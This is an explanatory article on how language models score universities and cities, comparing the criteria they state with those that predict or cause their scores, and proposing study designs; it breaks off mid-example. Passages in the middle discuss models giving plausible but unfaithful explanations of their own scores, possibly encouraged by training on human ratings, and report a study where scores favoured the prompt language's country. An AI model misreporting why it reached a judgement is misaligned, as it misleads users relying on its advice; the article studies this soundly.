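# Stated criteria and actual scoring when language models rank universities and cities

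## Scores, criteria and stated reasons

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will score a university or a city on request and usually give reasons. In a request from *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), the model is told to act as a school student's academic adviser, consider the pros and cons of Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua universities, give each "a total score out of 10" and explain the scores. It might give Harvard a 9 for its reputation and its graduates' careers, with a point off for tuition. It might give Kyoto a 7 for strong research and lower fees, with points off for offering little undergraduate teaching in English. Here the universities are the options, the criteria include reputation, careers and cost, and the written reasons are the rationale.

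Applicants consult chatbots about such choices, mostly at an early stage. UCAS, the charity that runs applications to British universities, surveyed more than 4,000 registered students in November 2025 for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). Of those who used AI, 48% had used it to explore higher education, and 61% of that group valued it for making comparisons. One teenager asked for a table of five universities with their distance and whether the course was accredited. Only 10% of AI users trusted it with important decisions. Among those who had used AI to explore higher education, 8% said they would be likely to drop a university after a negative response from AI, compared with 48% after a bad open day.

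Use in the United States is at a similar level. EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46% of more than 5,000 students used AI in their college search in October and November 2025, up from 26% that spring, and that 18% had removed a college from consideration because of information in AI search results. EAB sells recruitment advice to colleges, so it has an interest in the trend. Its 18% is also hard to compare with the British 8%, because UCAS asked students what they would do, while EAB asked what they had done. The information that put an American student off may also have been a plain fact, such as a missing course.

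The evidence is weaker for places to live. CivicScience (2026), a consumer-data firm, found that 59% of Americans planning a move were at least somewhat likely to use AI for research, as were 72% of those planning to leave their state. The survey measured intentions, and its question combined evaluating areas with searching listings and budgeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes renters who asked Claude for suggestions and for a map of places with a reasonable commute, then read reviews and toured buildings themselves.

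The criteria stated in a model's reply can differ from the criteria that predict its scores and from those that cause them. A criterion predicts the scores if a person who knew how a university stood on it could guess the number, and it causes them if changing it alone would change the number. Imagine a model whose replies cite teaching quality, but whose scores follow the published league tables almost exactly and cluster near the middle of the scale once someone replaces the universities' names with letters and keeps every fact about them. The stated criterion is teaching quality, but table position predicts the scores and a famous name causes them. Reading the reply is enough to identify the stated criteria, while identifying the predictive ones takes many scores and some statistics, and identifying the causal ones takes an experiment.

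### The weighted sum

The usual way to turn several criteria into one number is a weighted sum. Rate each option on each criterion, multiply every rating by the weight of its criterion, meaning its importance, and add up the results:

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \, r_{ij}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of option $i$, $r_{ij}$ is its rating on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The $m$ weights add up to 100%. Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, treat this formula as the common core of university rankings and note that people rank hospitals, countries and places to live in the same way.

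Take two invented universities. Cost appears as affordability, so that a higher rating is always better.

| | Reputation | Affordability | Careers | Score with weights 60/20/20 | Score with weights 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Corran | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

With the same ratings, Ashby wins if reputation carries 60% of the weight, and Corran wins if affordability does. Ashby leads by three points on reputation, and Corran leads by five on affordability. If careers stay at 20%, the order therefore flips when reputation has 50% and affordability 30%, where both universities score 7.1.

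A test of whether a model uses a criterion needs options that differ on that criterion. Both universities have a 7 in the careers column, so the weight on careers has no effect on which of them ranks higher. Even if a model put careers first in every rationale, the order of the two would not show whether it had given careers any weight.

Reversals of this kind are common in real tables. Huggins and Pachter (2018), in *Selecting universities*, used the seven category scores behind the 2008 US News ranking of 130 American universities to work out which orders were possible under any set of non-negative weights. Yale, third in the published table, beat first-placed Princeton under 26% of weightings. Twenty-seven universities could reach the top four under some weighting, though only nine did so under more than 5% of them. Positions further down the table depended heavily on the weights. Georgia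 Tech's range had to run from 25th to 73rd place to cover 95% of weightings. Dasdan and colleagues, using an older dataset, considered only weights a reader might find reasonable and could still move several universities to first place.

### A ranking with public weights

QS, a higher-education company, publishes the weights of its World University Rankings. It compiled the 2027 edition, released in June 2026, with the same method as the year before.

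| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Academic reputation | 30% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% |
| Employer reputation | 15% |
| Faculty–student ratio | 10% |
| Employment outcomes | 5% |
| International faculty ratio | 5% |
| International research network | 5% |
| International student ratio | 5% |
| Sustainability | 5% |
| International student diversity | 0% |

Half of a university's score comes from a survey of academics and from citations. The two indicators on employers and jobs add 20%, and no indicator measures what a student pays. The last row, student diversity, has no weight. According to QS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company piloted it as an unweighted indicator and will keep using the share of international students for the 2027 and 2028 rankings while it reviews how to measure diversity. A chatbot that lists diversity among its reasons may therefore be naming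 a criterion that is on the official list but contributes nothing to the score.

Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026) gives 33% of its weight to two reputation indicators, one for teaching and one for research, and none of its 17 indicators covers graduate employment or cost. For an applicant who cares about jobs, a fifth of the QS score is relevant and none of the Times Higher Education score is, though both publishers present their tables as comparisons of universities as a whole.

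The publisher's formula produces the scores in a published ranking, so the listed weights are the ones that determine them. (Both publishers put their indicators on a common scale before adding them up. Without that step, an indicator with a wide spread of values would count for more than its official weight.) But other criteria can predict much the same order. Dasdan and colleagues built a ranking from eleven attributes in a 1995 dataset, including rejection rate, graduation rate and the share of faculty with doctorates, but no opinion survey. Their top five were Caltech, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and their overall order agreed well with the best-known rankings. They admit that this was partly by construction. Even so, their result shows that one set of criteria can reproduce an order generated by another, because universities that do well on one measure tend to do well on the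 others. For the same reason, if a language model's scores follow research reputation, they might follow selectivity, wealth or fame about as well.

### What a model's "weights" are

A language model doesn't compute a weighted sum unless someone makes it do so. It generates a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far, and it produces the 7 for Kyoto by the same process as the adjectives around it. Engineers also call the billions of numbers inside the network "weights", but none of those numbers is the weight given to tuition.

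When discussing a model's criteria, "weight" has two other meanings. A stated weight is the importance a model says it gives a criterion, for instance "reputation, 40%". A revealed weight is estimated from behaviour, by finding the weights that would best reproduce many scores or choices if the model had used a weighted sum. The model may not have used one. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fit a formula of this kind to models' choices between pairs of options. They call the result an "operational reconstruction" and decline to treat it as ground truth. For example, a model might behave as though it excluded every university above a certain price and ranked the rest by fame. The fitting procedure would still return a weight for cost, but that weight would describe the model's behaviour badly.

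Economists distinguished people's stated preferences from their revealed preferences long before anyone applied the distinction to models. *Sorting Big Data by Revealed Preference with Application to College Ranking* (Hu, 2020) uses revealed preferences to rank colleges without choosing any criteria. When a student holds several offers and accepts one, that choice already reflects tuition, distance from home, sports and whatever else mattered to the family. This avoids arguments about weights, but an accepted offer shows only which college the student chose, not whether cost or sports decided it.

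Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, extend the terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" to language models. A stated preference is a principle that a model gives in answer to a general question, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reject that usage because a decision about a hypothetical case has no consequences for the model. In their experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. A study of university scores probably could not meet this standard, because the scores have no consequences for the model that gives them. In this field, "revealed" therefore has the weaker sense of "visible in the scores".

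Stated and revealed weights can also differ because of how a researcher measures a criterion, even when the statement is true. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot replies with their ratings of 29,347 replies. People who prioritised a quality favoured replies from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. In university rankings, cost could similarly mean the advertised tuition fee, the fee after financial aid, or the price of a room nearby. A model's scores may follow only one of these, and a researcher who measured another would wrongly report that the model disregards cost.

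### Plausible and faithful rationales

A language model generates each word from the words already there, so its stated reasons can contribute to a score only if they come before it. Reasons given after the score may still correctly describe what produced it. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. Many current models produce a long one before the visible reply begins, and a prompt that asks for an analysis of each university before the scores produces a short one.

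A rationale can be good in two separate ways, wherever it appears. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "Strong research, but few courses in English" is a plausible reason for Kyoto's 7, but both claims could be true without having influenced the score. "Harvard gets a 10 because its name appears so often next to words of praise" would persuade few applicants, though it might be faithful.

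Reading an explanation closely does not reveal whether it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human judgement of a rationale therefore measures only its plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish a match either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlighting, because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but it would have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

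Chatbots in particular may be better at giving plausible explanations than faithful ones. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their replies, and a rater can reward a convincing explanation far more easily than a faithful one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls models' explanations of themselves "plausible by default" and suggests that training on human feedback could work against faithfulness. This is an argument about incentives, and finding out how often a given model's reasons are unfaithful requires measurement.

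When a model scores universities and cities, faithfulness can be measured under a narrower definition, by which a rationale is faithful if it names the factors that in fact changed the output. If a model says that high fees lowered Harvard's score by a point, reducing the fee in the prompt and changing nothing else should raise the score. A single failure would not show that the model's rationales are unfaithful in general. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input. A model's remarks about cost might hold for mid-priced universities but not for Harvard, whose fame may outweigh every other factor.

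There is no agreed scale yet for how faithfully a model explains its decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Any claim that a model explains its rankings faithfully should therefore include the name of the test used.

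## Asking models for their criteria, and what they answered

The most direct evidence on which criteria models name for universities comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote the prompt about Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua. They mainly studied whether a model's advice changes with the language of the prompt, and they covered the scoring in detail. They also asked models about their criteria to check that result, and reported the answers in one paragraph of an appendix.

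### How the study collected scores

In each of the three tasks, the prompt cast the model as an experienced adviser whose client had narrowed the choice to three options. The client was a school student applying to universities, an employee moving to a new city, or a customer planning a short trip. Each prompt asked for pros and cons and scores out of ten, with a written analysis of each option before the scores. The prompts gave no budget, subject, family or home country for the client. They told the model to work from "the scoring criteria" but did not include any.

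The options were universities from the 2024 QS ranking, relocation cities with the largest economies by 2022 GDP, and travel destinations from a list of 100 leading city destinations by the market research firm Euromonitor. The researchers chose four English-speaking countries, five countries where one other language dominates (China, Japan, France, Germany and South Korea), and Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland. They added one representative from each of six regions of the Global South and relaxed the university cut-off for these from the QS top 100 to the top 200.

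Each set of three contained one changing option and a fixed pair, one from an English-speaking country and the other from elsewhere. For example, if the pair were Stanford and Peking University, the changing option might be Kyoto in one set and Melbourne in another, listed in the same position. The researchers ran hundreds of such sets in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German on three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, all 2024 versions. They also repeated the university task without the written analyses, and with male and female applicants.

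This selection limits what the study can show about criteria, because nearly every university had a strong reputation and every relocation city had a large economy. A student choosing between a famous university and a local college might get quite different reasons.

### The criteria the models named

Once a model had given its scores, the researchers prompted it to justify its ranking on "ten key criteria". They report these as the most mentioned:

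- academic reputation and rankings
- curriculum and faculty
- location and environment
- career opportunities, with the alumni network and post-graduation visas
- cost of education and living

The paper says it lists five factors, but its punctuation separates them into six, with the alumni network and visas together as one item. Combining that item with career opportunities gives five, which makes sense because both alumni networks and visas help graduates find work. The grouping can also change which criterion comes first. Suppose that, out of 100 rationales, 80 mention reputation, 60 mention careers, and another 25 mention alumni or visas but not careers. Reputation comes first if careers are counted separately, but the combined careers category comes first with 85.

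The paper does not give the full list of ten criteria, the counts behind "most mentioned" or the wording of the second prompt. It also does not specify whether the researchers supplied the ten criteria or each model produced its own. The phrase "most mentioned" suggests that each model produced its own, because models that had to address the same ten criteria would have mentioned all of them. The difference matters because the three models' five favourites from a list the researchers wrote would partly reflect the researchers' choices, not just the models'.

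Cost is on the models' list, although neither QS nor Times Higher Education measures it. The list therefore goes beyond the published rankings and is closer to what an applicant would ask about. It doesn't show whether cost affected the scores the models gave.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed "significant emphasis" on diversity, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 put little emphasis on it. This is the only difference in named criteria that Liu and colleagues describe, and their conclusion that models prioritise criteria differently appears to rest on it. They give no numbers, so it is unclear whether Sonnet mentioned diversity in most of its rationales or placed it high in a few. "Diversity" could also mean the students' nationalities, their ethnic or social backgrounds, or the range of courses. The finding therefore supports only the claim that one 2024 model brought up a subject that two others mostly left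 out, and it gives no grounds for expecting the same of later Claude models.

By contrast, the paper found that models ranked the importance of factors consistently across languages, although their scores tended to favour countries whose language the prompt used. The abstract of the published version nevertheless reports biases in the "reasoning structure" of non-English replies. Both findings could be true if models named the same criteria in every language but reasoned from them differently.

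### What models name for cities

Liu and colleagues report the scores models gave cities, but no list of criteria for the relocation or travel tasks. The list they published fits universities, and only part of it could apply to cities, which have jobs, costs and an environment but no curriculum or alumni network.

The available evidence on newer models is mostly single answers. On the website of Opper, an AI vendor, Claude Opus 4.6 chose San Francisco over Los Angeles, mainly for its natural beauty combined with urban density, its public transport and walkability, and its food and culture. Cost was not among these main reasons. For *I Asked ChatGPT the Worst Place for the Middle Class To Live*, the personal finance site GOBankingRates asked ChatGPT for the worst place in the United States for a middle-class household. Its criteria were mostly financial: cost of living relative to income,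 tax burden, housing affordability and quality of life. This contrast may have nothing to do with the models, because the questions also differed, and one about middle-class households is likely to produce an answer about money.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) lists five criteria for choosing between Bengaluru, Mumbai and Delhi: jobs, cost, safety, climate and lifestyle. The paper uses them to illustrate why such a question has no single right answer. No model produced the list, so it isn't evidence of how models answer when asked for their criteria, but it could serve as a starting point for a study.

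Larger recent studies have not asked models for their criteria. In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models rated anonymous profiles of real cities on how typical each was of a city, using 40 kinds of data such as population growth and tree cover. The researchers chose the 40, and the models never had to say which ones mattered. For universities, *Where Should I Study?* (2025) evaluates models' recommendations on its own measures, including QS prestige and academic fit. The question that Liu and colleagues asked three models about universities still needs to be asked about cities, with the answers counted, and that study will require several choices about format.

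### Free mention or a fixed list

An open question lets a model bring up criteria that the researcher had not thought of. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), which argues for open questions when models simulate survey respondents, recommends them where the full range of answers is unknown, partly because they avoid suggesting an answer. A fixed list suggests answers, so if it includes diversity, a model that would never have raised diversity will still give it a rank or some points. A criterion missing from the list cannot appear.

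When models state their criteria in their own words, researchers must code the answers, sorting different wordings into categories. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that researchers running human surveys must reduce free answers to something simpler, such as topics, before they can compare them numerically. A coder might count "affordable rents", "value for money" and "low taxes" as one criterion or three.

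Language models can sort open answers into categories, but they can't code every answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on when an AI agent should ask before acting, and in one format it replaced the four labelled options with a request for a sentence or two. Two other models then coded each answer as one of the four decisions. They agreed on a decision for 1,095 of the 1,440 answers, or 76%. Another 130 could not be coded, all of them from Qwen, a Chinese model. Criteria for cities would need more than four categories, so agreement could well be lower. Leaving out uncodable answers can also skew comparisons between models, since here it would have changed only Qwen's results.

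Even an open-ended question can suggest answers through its wording. The English university prompt in Liu and colleagues' study introduces an "academic career planning advisor" with "a good reputation". If the second prompt continued the same conversation, the words "academic", "career" and "reputation" were already in it when the models named academic reputation and career opportunities. The models would probably have named reputation anyway, but a rerun with a plainly described adviser would show whether they do.

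Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, offer a more systematic way to use free questions. They borrow free listing from anthropology, where researchers ask many people to list, say, the illnesses they know, and treat items that come early and often as the most salient. Their version asks each model for a ranked list many times, groups items with similar meanings, and calculates a salience for each group:

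$$\text{salience}(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k(c), \qquad v_k(c) = 1 - \frac{p_k(c) - 1}{\ell_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of lists, $v_k(c)$ is what criterion $c$ earns in list $k$, $p_k(c)$ is its position there, and $\ell_k$ is the length of that list. In a list of five, first place earns 1, second place 0.8, and so on down to 0.2. A criterion missing from a list earns nothing. Take four invented answers to a request for the five most important criteria in choosing a city:

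| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs | Housing cost | Safety | Transport | Climate |
| 2 | Housing cost | Jobs | Transport | Safety | Culture |
| 3 | Jobs | Housing cost | Safety | Culture | Transport |
| 4 | Visa rules | Jobs | Housing cost | Safety | Transport |

Jobs has a salience of (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.90, housing cost has 0.80, and safety has 0.50. Visa rules has 0.25 because it came first in the only list that included it, while culture appeared in two lists but has only 0.15. Since the formula combines frequency with position, it helps to also report how many lists included each criterion. Jobs is six times as salient as culture, which only means that it appeared sooner and more often in the model's lists, not that it has six times the weight.

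Wigler and Tsfasman add an echo check, which counts how many items are close in meaning to words in the question. In the GOBankingRates example, an echo check could compare the list with one for a question that leaves out "middle-class".

They applied the method to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 everyday prompts that ranged from jokes to advice. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the prompts. Yet a simple classifier, given only which concepts a model had named and how prominently, identified the model 88% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. This mix of overlap and difference fits Liu and colleagues' study, where all three models shared a core of criteria and one of them added diversity. The support is indirect, since the prompts were not about ranking universities or cities.

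The 88% comes from runs in which the models also had to adopt one of five invented personalities. With the model held constant, the classifier picked the right personality only 32% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An adviser persona may shift the criteria somewhat, but probably less than changing the model would. This result may not apply to adviser personas, though, because a job description is different from a personality.

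### Ranks, points or ratings

Once the criteria are settled, the model can indicate how important each one is by putting them in order, dividing 100 points among them, or rating each on a scale.

Ranks are easy to produce and compare, but they don't show how much more one criterion matters than another. Of the two invented universities used earlier, Ashby scores 9 for reputation, 4 for affordability and 7 for careers, and Corran scores 6, 9 and 7. If one model gives 50 points to reputation, 30 to careers and 20 to affordability, and another gives them 36, 34 and 30, both rank the criteria in the same order. A study that collected only ranks would therefore report perfect agreement between the two models, even though the first model's weights put Ashby ahead by 7.4 to 6.9 and the second model's put Corran ahead by 7.2 to 6.8.

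When a model divides a fixed number of points among criteria, the points can be used directly as stated weights in a weighted sum. The model also has to make trade-offs, because giving more points to one criterion leaves fewer for the others. But the points depend heavily on how the researcher divides up the list of criteria. If "cost" becomes "tuition", "rent" and "living expenses", a model that spreads its points fairly evenly will give cost three shares instead of one.

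A model rating criteria doesn't have to trade one off against another, so it may call everything very important. Rating scales also run in different directions. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) asks models questions from a survey in which 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means very little or no importance. One question asks how important living in a desirable area would be in choosing an ideal job. A model used to scales where higher is better could answer 5 to mean very important, and the researcher would record the opposite. Reversing the scale for half the questions would reveal this.

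*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) shows how far the format of a question can change a model's answer. The study put the same questions to three small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) as multiple choice, as statements to agree or disagree with on a scale, and as open questions. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice format but answered "the boy" to the open question. On a five-point scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths. Across the whole study, changing the format was enough to reverse the order of results. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models and lists of criteria, since the study tested only small models on gender bias. The paper's remedy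 does carry over, which is to use more than one format and to trust a difference between models more if it appears in each.

Comparisons of prompt formats can easily change two things at once. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) compares a request for the three most likely diagnoses, in order, with a request for a probability for all nine. The second prompt also included an instruction not to name a chosen answer, which could have caused a difference between the two. To separate the causes, the researchers had to add another version that asked for nine probabilities without that instruction. The equivalent mistake with cities would be to compare "rank your top three criteria and explain" with "divide 100 points among these ten, with no commentary".

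Researchers must also choose whether to ask about criteria one at a time or all together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had models rate how typical 48 cities were, first from each kind of data separately and then from complete 40-line profiles. The two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.26 and 0.70, depending on the model, where 1 would mean an identical order. Although these ratings measured typicality rather than importance, the result suggests that importance ratings collected one by one may not match those a model would give when asked about the whole list.

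### Before or after the scores, and in which conversation

Liu and colleagues asked for criteria after the model had given its scores. By then the conversation contains the model's own analyses, and it can produce a plausible list by summarising them. If the analysis of Kyoto listed the lack of courses in English as a drawback, language of teaching is likely to be among the criteria. Such a list is specific to the options, which is useful, but it repeats earlier text and adds little evidence about what produced the scores.

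Asking for the criteria first avoids that problem, but the stated criteria can then influence the scores. A model that has just put cost at the top of its list may mark Harvard down further than it otherwise would. The study gives some reason to take this seriously, because the gaps between languages changed when the models wrote no analysis before scoring.

Asking for criteria in a fresh conversation keeps the scores and the criteria from influencing each other, but it makes the answer more general. A model asked what matters in a university may list five textbook criteria, then score Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua on something it considered only because it saw those names. Naming the options in the fresh conversation, without their scores, is a reasonable compromise. The paper does not specify whether its second prompt continued the first conversation, although the phrase "justify its rankings"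 implies that the model could at least see its scores.

When a model lists its criteria after scoring, a simple control is to give it a set of scores it never produced, for instance with Harvard's and Kyoto's numbers swapped, and ask for the criteria behind them. If it names the same criteria in the same order as before, the list depends more on the question than on the scores.

### Repeated samples and the order of the list

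The same model can name different criteria each time it answers, so one reply is weak evidence that it omits a criterion. If a model mentions diversity in one reply out of five, there is an 11% chance that ten replies will all leave it out. Comparing models takes even more runs. If two models each mention a criterion half the time, their counts over ten replies will differ by four or more about 12% of the time by chance. Merzlyakova and colleagues collected ten answers per question and format, while *DelegationBench* used five. Wigler and Tsfasman combined two wordings, up to three levels of randomness and five runs of each, for up to 30 lists per model and prompt. Varying the wording helps because running one prompt fifty times does not remove the effect of its wording.

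When a model gives ratings, a researcher can sometimes read the probability it assigns to each number instead of sampling answers. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), in which models rate the safety of neighbourhoods from 1 to 10, records both the most likely number and an average of all ten, weighted by probability. Suppose a model rates the importance of cost on a five-point scale and gives 4 a probability of 40%, 3 a probability of 35%, and 2 a probability of 25%. The most likely answer is 4, but the weighted average is 3.15. The average reflects the model's uncertainty, which the single answer leaves out, but a researcher can calculate it this way only if the model's developer makes the probabilities available.

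Order can matter as much as wording. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the 40 lines in their city profiles, the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the model. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between requests from academics of different rank. In its main estimates, two of the alternative orders cut the odds of choosing a tenured professor by a factor of about 330 compared with the baseline order. The uncertainty range runs from about 20 to more than 5,000, but even a factor of 20 would outweigh most real preferences. Lists of criteria might be less sensitive to order than the data and options reordered in these studies, but there is no good reason to assume so.

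With three items, a researcher can run all six orders, as Merzlyakova and colleagues did for one of their datasets. Ten criteria have more than 3.6 million orders, which is too many to run. Instead, a researcher can rotate the list, moving the first criterion to the end after each run, so that ten runs put every criterion in every position once. Running each rotation in reverse as well switches which of any two criteria comes first.

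### A worked plan for cities

A study of cities could begin by asking each model to list the five most important criteria for someone choosing where to live, without giving it any to choose from. The study would use two wordings of the question and run each ten times, in a new conversation each time. Two coders would sort the 20 lists from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and a third person would settle disagreements. The study would still count answers that the coders could not classify, under a separate heading.

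Criteria that appear in at least three lists from any model then go into one fixed list for all the models. The list also includes any of the five criteria from *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* that are missing, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the models under study. The last item is a decoy that should hardly matter, such as the age of the city hall. If this makes eight items, using all eight rotations of the list and their reverses takes 16 runs, and the model divides 100 points among the items in each run. A model that gives the decoy as many points as safety is probably just spreading its points across the list.

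The 16 runs should take place three times: in a fresh conversation that names the cities, just before the model scores them, and just after. Those 48 runs and the 20 free lists make 68 runs for each model, not counting any control with swapped scores. Readers could compare models using results such as "safety appeared in 14 of 20 lists and received 12 points on average", but not using vague descriptions such as "significant emphasis".

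## Why similar stated criteria can accompany different scores

The models that Liu and colleagues tested named much the same criteria in every language, but their scores changed with the language of the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for advice on university applications, it gave Tsinghua 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese. The Chinese reply emphasized the university's strengths and dismissed its drawbacks. The researchers picked this pair of replies as an illustration, and the average differences over hundreds of sets of options are smaller.

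### How far the scores moved

The study compares the spread of scores in each language with the spread in all six languages together, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of all scores that equal $x$, $Q(x)$ is the same share in one language, and $M$ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they overlap less. Suppose a model splits its scores evenly between 8 and 9 overall, but in Chinese gives 8 a quarter of the time and 9 the rest. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.05. Some software reports the square root instead, which here would be 0.22, so the study's values are easier to compare with one another than to interpret on their own.

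| Task | Model | English | Language with the highest value | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | French, 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Universities | GPT-4 | 0.28 | German, 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Universities | Sonnet | 0.38 | Chinese, 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Relocation | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | French, 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relocation | GPT-4 | 0.34 | German, 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Relocation | Sonnet | 0.37 | Chinese, 0.60 | 0.39 |

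GPT-4 has the lowest divergence for English in both tasks but the highest average for relocation. However, the measure doesn't show the direction of the differences. If a model gave every university an extra point in Chinese, the divergence for Chinese would be high even though the universities' ranking stayed the same and no country gained an advantage over another.

To measure local-language bias, the researchers subtracted the mean score of a country's universities across all six languages from their mean score in that country's language. A positive gap means the universities score higher in their own country's language. The researchers calculated the gap for prompts that asked for a written analysis before the scores and for prompts that did not. The last column below averages their figures for Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States.

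| Model | Written analysis | China | Japan | South Korea | France | Germany | English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
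| Sonnet | No | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

These numbers slightly understate the effect because the six-language mean includes the local language. If all six languages count equally, GPT-3.5's gap of 0.68 for China becomes a gap of 0.82 between Chinese and the average of the other five. That is still far below the three-point gap in the Tsinghua example. The study reports no such table for cities, but its plots show a similar pattern for East Asian countries in the relocation and travel tasks.

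The table has no error bars, but the runs with male and female applicants give a rough idea of how stable the figures are. GPT-4's gap for South Korea was 0.33 when the prompt did not specify the applicant's gender, 0.73 for a female applicant and 0.75 for a male one. Specifying either gender raised the gap by about the same amount, so the cause was probably the changed wording or chance. GPT-3.5's gap for China fell from 0.68 to 0.48 and 0.46 when gender was specified. A difference of 0.2 between two cells of the table is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion. The evidence that there is a gap for China is stronger, because the gap was positive for all three models in all four versions of the prompt.

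### From similar criteria to national bias

A model could score Tsinghua higher in Chinese without being biased towards China if it weighted factors differently in Chinese, for example by giving research more weight than cost. Liu and colleagues rejected this explanation because the models ranked the importance of factors consistently across languages. They concluded that the gaps come from "implicit nationality bias rather than varying factor valuations". In their appendix, however, they concluded from the same observation that "different languages internalize these evaluation criteria differently". If this means that a model applies the same criteria differently in Chinese and English, then valuations do vary, and they were wrong to rule this out in the main text.

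A model's scores can differ between languages for several reasons, even when its stated criteria are similar. It may weight the criteria differently. It may keep the same weights but rate the university differently on a criterion, for example by giving Tsinghua's reputation an 8 in English and a 10 in Chinese. Or it may respond directly to the country, the name or the language, apart from any criterion. A list of important criteria is evidence only about the weights, and only if it accurately reflects the weights the model used, which is uncertain when the model writes the list after scoring.

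Arithmetic gives a better reason to doubt that weights explain the Tsinghua example. A weighted average can't exceed its highest rating. If GPT-3.5 rated Tsinghua 8, 8 and 6 on three criteria in English, no choice of weights could raise the score above 8. Changing the weights alone could produce a 10 only if some criterion already had a 10 in English and got all the weight in Chinese. This argument doesn't depend on the model's descriptions of its own scoring, but it rules out much less when the gap is small. With ratings of 10 and 5, moving 14% of the weight from the lower to the higher raises the score by 0.7, about the size of GPT-3.5's average gap for China.

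Favouring a country also does not always create a gap between languages. *Where Should I Study?* found that three small models disproportionately recommended universities in the Global North, but a model that did this equally in every language would show no local-language gap. An explanation of the Chinese case has to account for why the preference changes with the language.

### Splitting a gap into weights, ratings and a remainder

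To separate the sources, write the score in each language as a weighted sum plus a remainder $u$, which is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. The gap between Chinese (Z) and English (E) is then

$$s_Z - s_E = \sum_j \bar{r}_j\,(w_{jZ} - w_{jE}) + \sum_j \bar{w}_j\,(r_{jZ} - r_{jE}) + (u_Z - u_E)$$

where a bar marks the average of the two languages. The first sum is the part due to weights and the second is the part due to ratings. Labour economists split pay gaps between groups in a similar way.

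The following example is invented, except for the observed scores of 7 and 10. The study contains no ratings by criterion.

| | Weight in both languages | English rating | Chinese rating | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Careers | 0.3 | 8 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Affordability | 0.3 | 6 | 8 | 0.6 |
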